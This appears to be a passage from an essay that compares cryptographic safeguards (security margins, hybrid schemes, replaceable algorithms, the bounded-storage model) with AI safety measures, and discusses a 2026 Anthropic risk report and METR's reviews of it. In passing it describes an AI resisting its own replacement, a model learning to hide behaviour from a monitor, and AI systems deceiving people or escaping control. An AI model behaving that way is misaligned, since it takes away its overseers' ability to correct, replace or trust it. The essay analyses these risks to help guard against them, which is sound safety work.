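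Even a correct proof can leave such a failure in place. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software together with machine-checked proofs that it met its specifications. Their implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that relies on unstructured lattices, had a defect in the part that encodes data. The paper traces the defect to a gap that standards bodies could close by publishing machine-readable specifications. Standard test cases, trials with other software and human review caught the errors that the proofs missed, and none of these checks required progress on lattice problems.

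This matters for alignment because alignment's definitions are much less settled than those of cryptography. Even if every theorem is correct, engineers can overlook a channel through which a device leaks information, and the judges of a debate can make systematic errors. As AI systems improve, they will probably find gaps between a formal condition and what people meant by it before they break a well-studied hardness assumption. A permanent limit on computation wouldn't close those gaps.

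### Remedies that cryptographers use

The simplest precaution is a security margin. AES-128 has ten rounds, although the best attacks of this kind reach only seven, and the review group advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support. A margin works well against faster hardware but can fail against a better algorithm. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps for an n-bit key, going from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹²⁸. If somebody finds an attack that takes n⁵ steps, the same change multiplies it by only 32. Margins also have drawbacks. Doubling HAWK's keys could restore the lost security, but the scheme would then lose much of its appeal.

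AI developers can leave a margin too, for example by deploying only models well below the level at which they could defeat the safeguards, but they can't calculate how large it is. A cryptographer can work out how much more computation an attacker needs for each bit added to a key, while nobody has a comparable unit for an AI system's ability to deceive people or escape control. Quantilizers come closest to providing one, since halving 1/q halves the bound on expected harm, but developers still have to know the base rate of harm.

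Engineers can also combine schemes that depend on different assumptions. In a simple hybrid, the sender and receiver use each scheme to agree on a key, then XOR the two keys. If either key looks random to an eavesdropper, so does the result, for the same reason that a one-time pad hides a message. Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually in a hybrid with an older algorithm. But one powerful AI system might break both schemes, so their failures may not be independent.

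The alignment counterpart is to use several safeguards, such as monitoring the model and limiting what it can access, but no theorem guarantees that the combination is as strong as its strongest part. Safeguards can even weaken each other. For instance, a model trained not to set off a monitor may learn to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

Cryptographers also try to make schemes easy to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Replacing a scheme doesn't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded, but it limits later damage.

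A deployed AI may be much harder to replace than a weak cipher. If its developers have released the weights, they can't recall the copies. Companies may have come to depend on it, and its developers may be using it to write or check its successor's code. Unlike a cipher, an AI that pursues a goal may also have a reason to prevent its own replacement, like the robot that fetches coffee. Developers therefore need to plan the replacement while they can still carry it out, and decide in advance what evidence would make them do it.

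### A limit that has to hold only once

In the bounded-storage model, which the cryptographer Ueli Maurer introduced in the early 1990s, an eavesdropper has limited storage but unlimited computing power. A public source broadcasts random bits faster than anyone can store them. The sender and receiver share a short secret key that picks out, say, 100 positions in each block of the broadcast. They XOR the bits at those positions to get one bit of a one-time pad per block.

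The eavesdropper doesn't know which positions matter while the broadcast is running. If it stores half of each block, it has all 100 bits with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If even one is missing, the pad bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 to the eavesdropper. More general proofs cover an eavesdropper that stores summaries of the block instead of individual bits.

Michael Rabin, who developed an encryption method from this model, emphasised that the secrecy lasts. An eavesdropper who learns the key after the broadcast still can't recover the message, because the bits they didn't store no longer exist anywhere. Better algorithms, bigger disks and quantum computers don't help if they arrive after the broadcast. The storage limit only has to hold during the broadcast, and engineers can estimate it from the hardware that exists then. A cipher that relies on a hardness assumption needs the limit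 on what attackers can compute to hold for as long as the message must stay secret.

Some precautions in AI safety have this form because they limit what a system has seen instead of what it can work out. If developers choose test questions at random after they have frozen a model's weights, the model can't have memorised the choice, however capable it is. In the safety case based on debate, the developers reset the datacentre after each job, so a later copy can't read notes that existed only there. But these guarantees depend on developers having found every channel that could carry information, and a capable model may infer a missing fact from the data it does have. They also cover only secrets and coordination. An AI can still do harm with the knowledge and permissions it has, and judging that risk often depends on how capable it is.

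### A judgement that rests on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. It argues that misalignment in those models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

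METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report.

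A judgement of this kind fails Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, because it doesn't show that the models would be safe with more power. It can still be a good reason to use existing models. It is more like a cryptographer's claim that attackers can't currently perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps than like a hardness assumption, which cryptographers hope will keep holding. AI developers are working to make their models more capable, so anyone who relies on limited capability should expect the limit to fail and try to estimate when.

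The judgement that a model cannot defeat its safeguards can lapse when a more capable model arrives, but it can also lapse for an existing model. Developers may give the model more computing time, better tools or access to more systems, or run many copies together. They may also discover that earlier tests underestimated it, as the first AES runs did. Suppose a model would have to be four times as capable, on some measure, to defeat the safeguards, though in practice nobody knows this factor. If the measure doubles every four months, the judgement lasts at most eight months, and less if developers improve the tools in the meantime.

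The margin may already be thin for the risk that AI systems would greatly speed up AI research. METR examined this risk in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time with access to extensive non-public data. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's report also lists the possibility that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a judgement based on limited capability could stop being valid before the next scheduled review.
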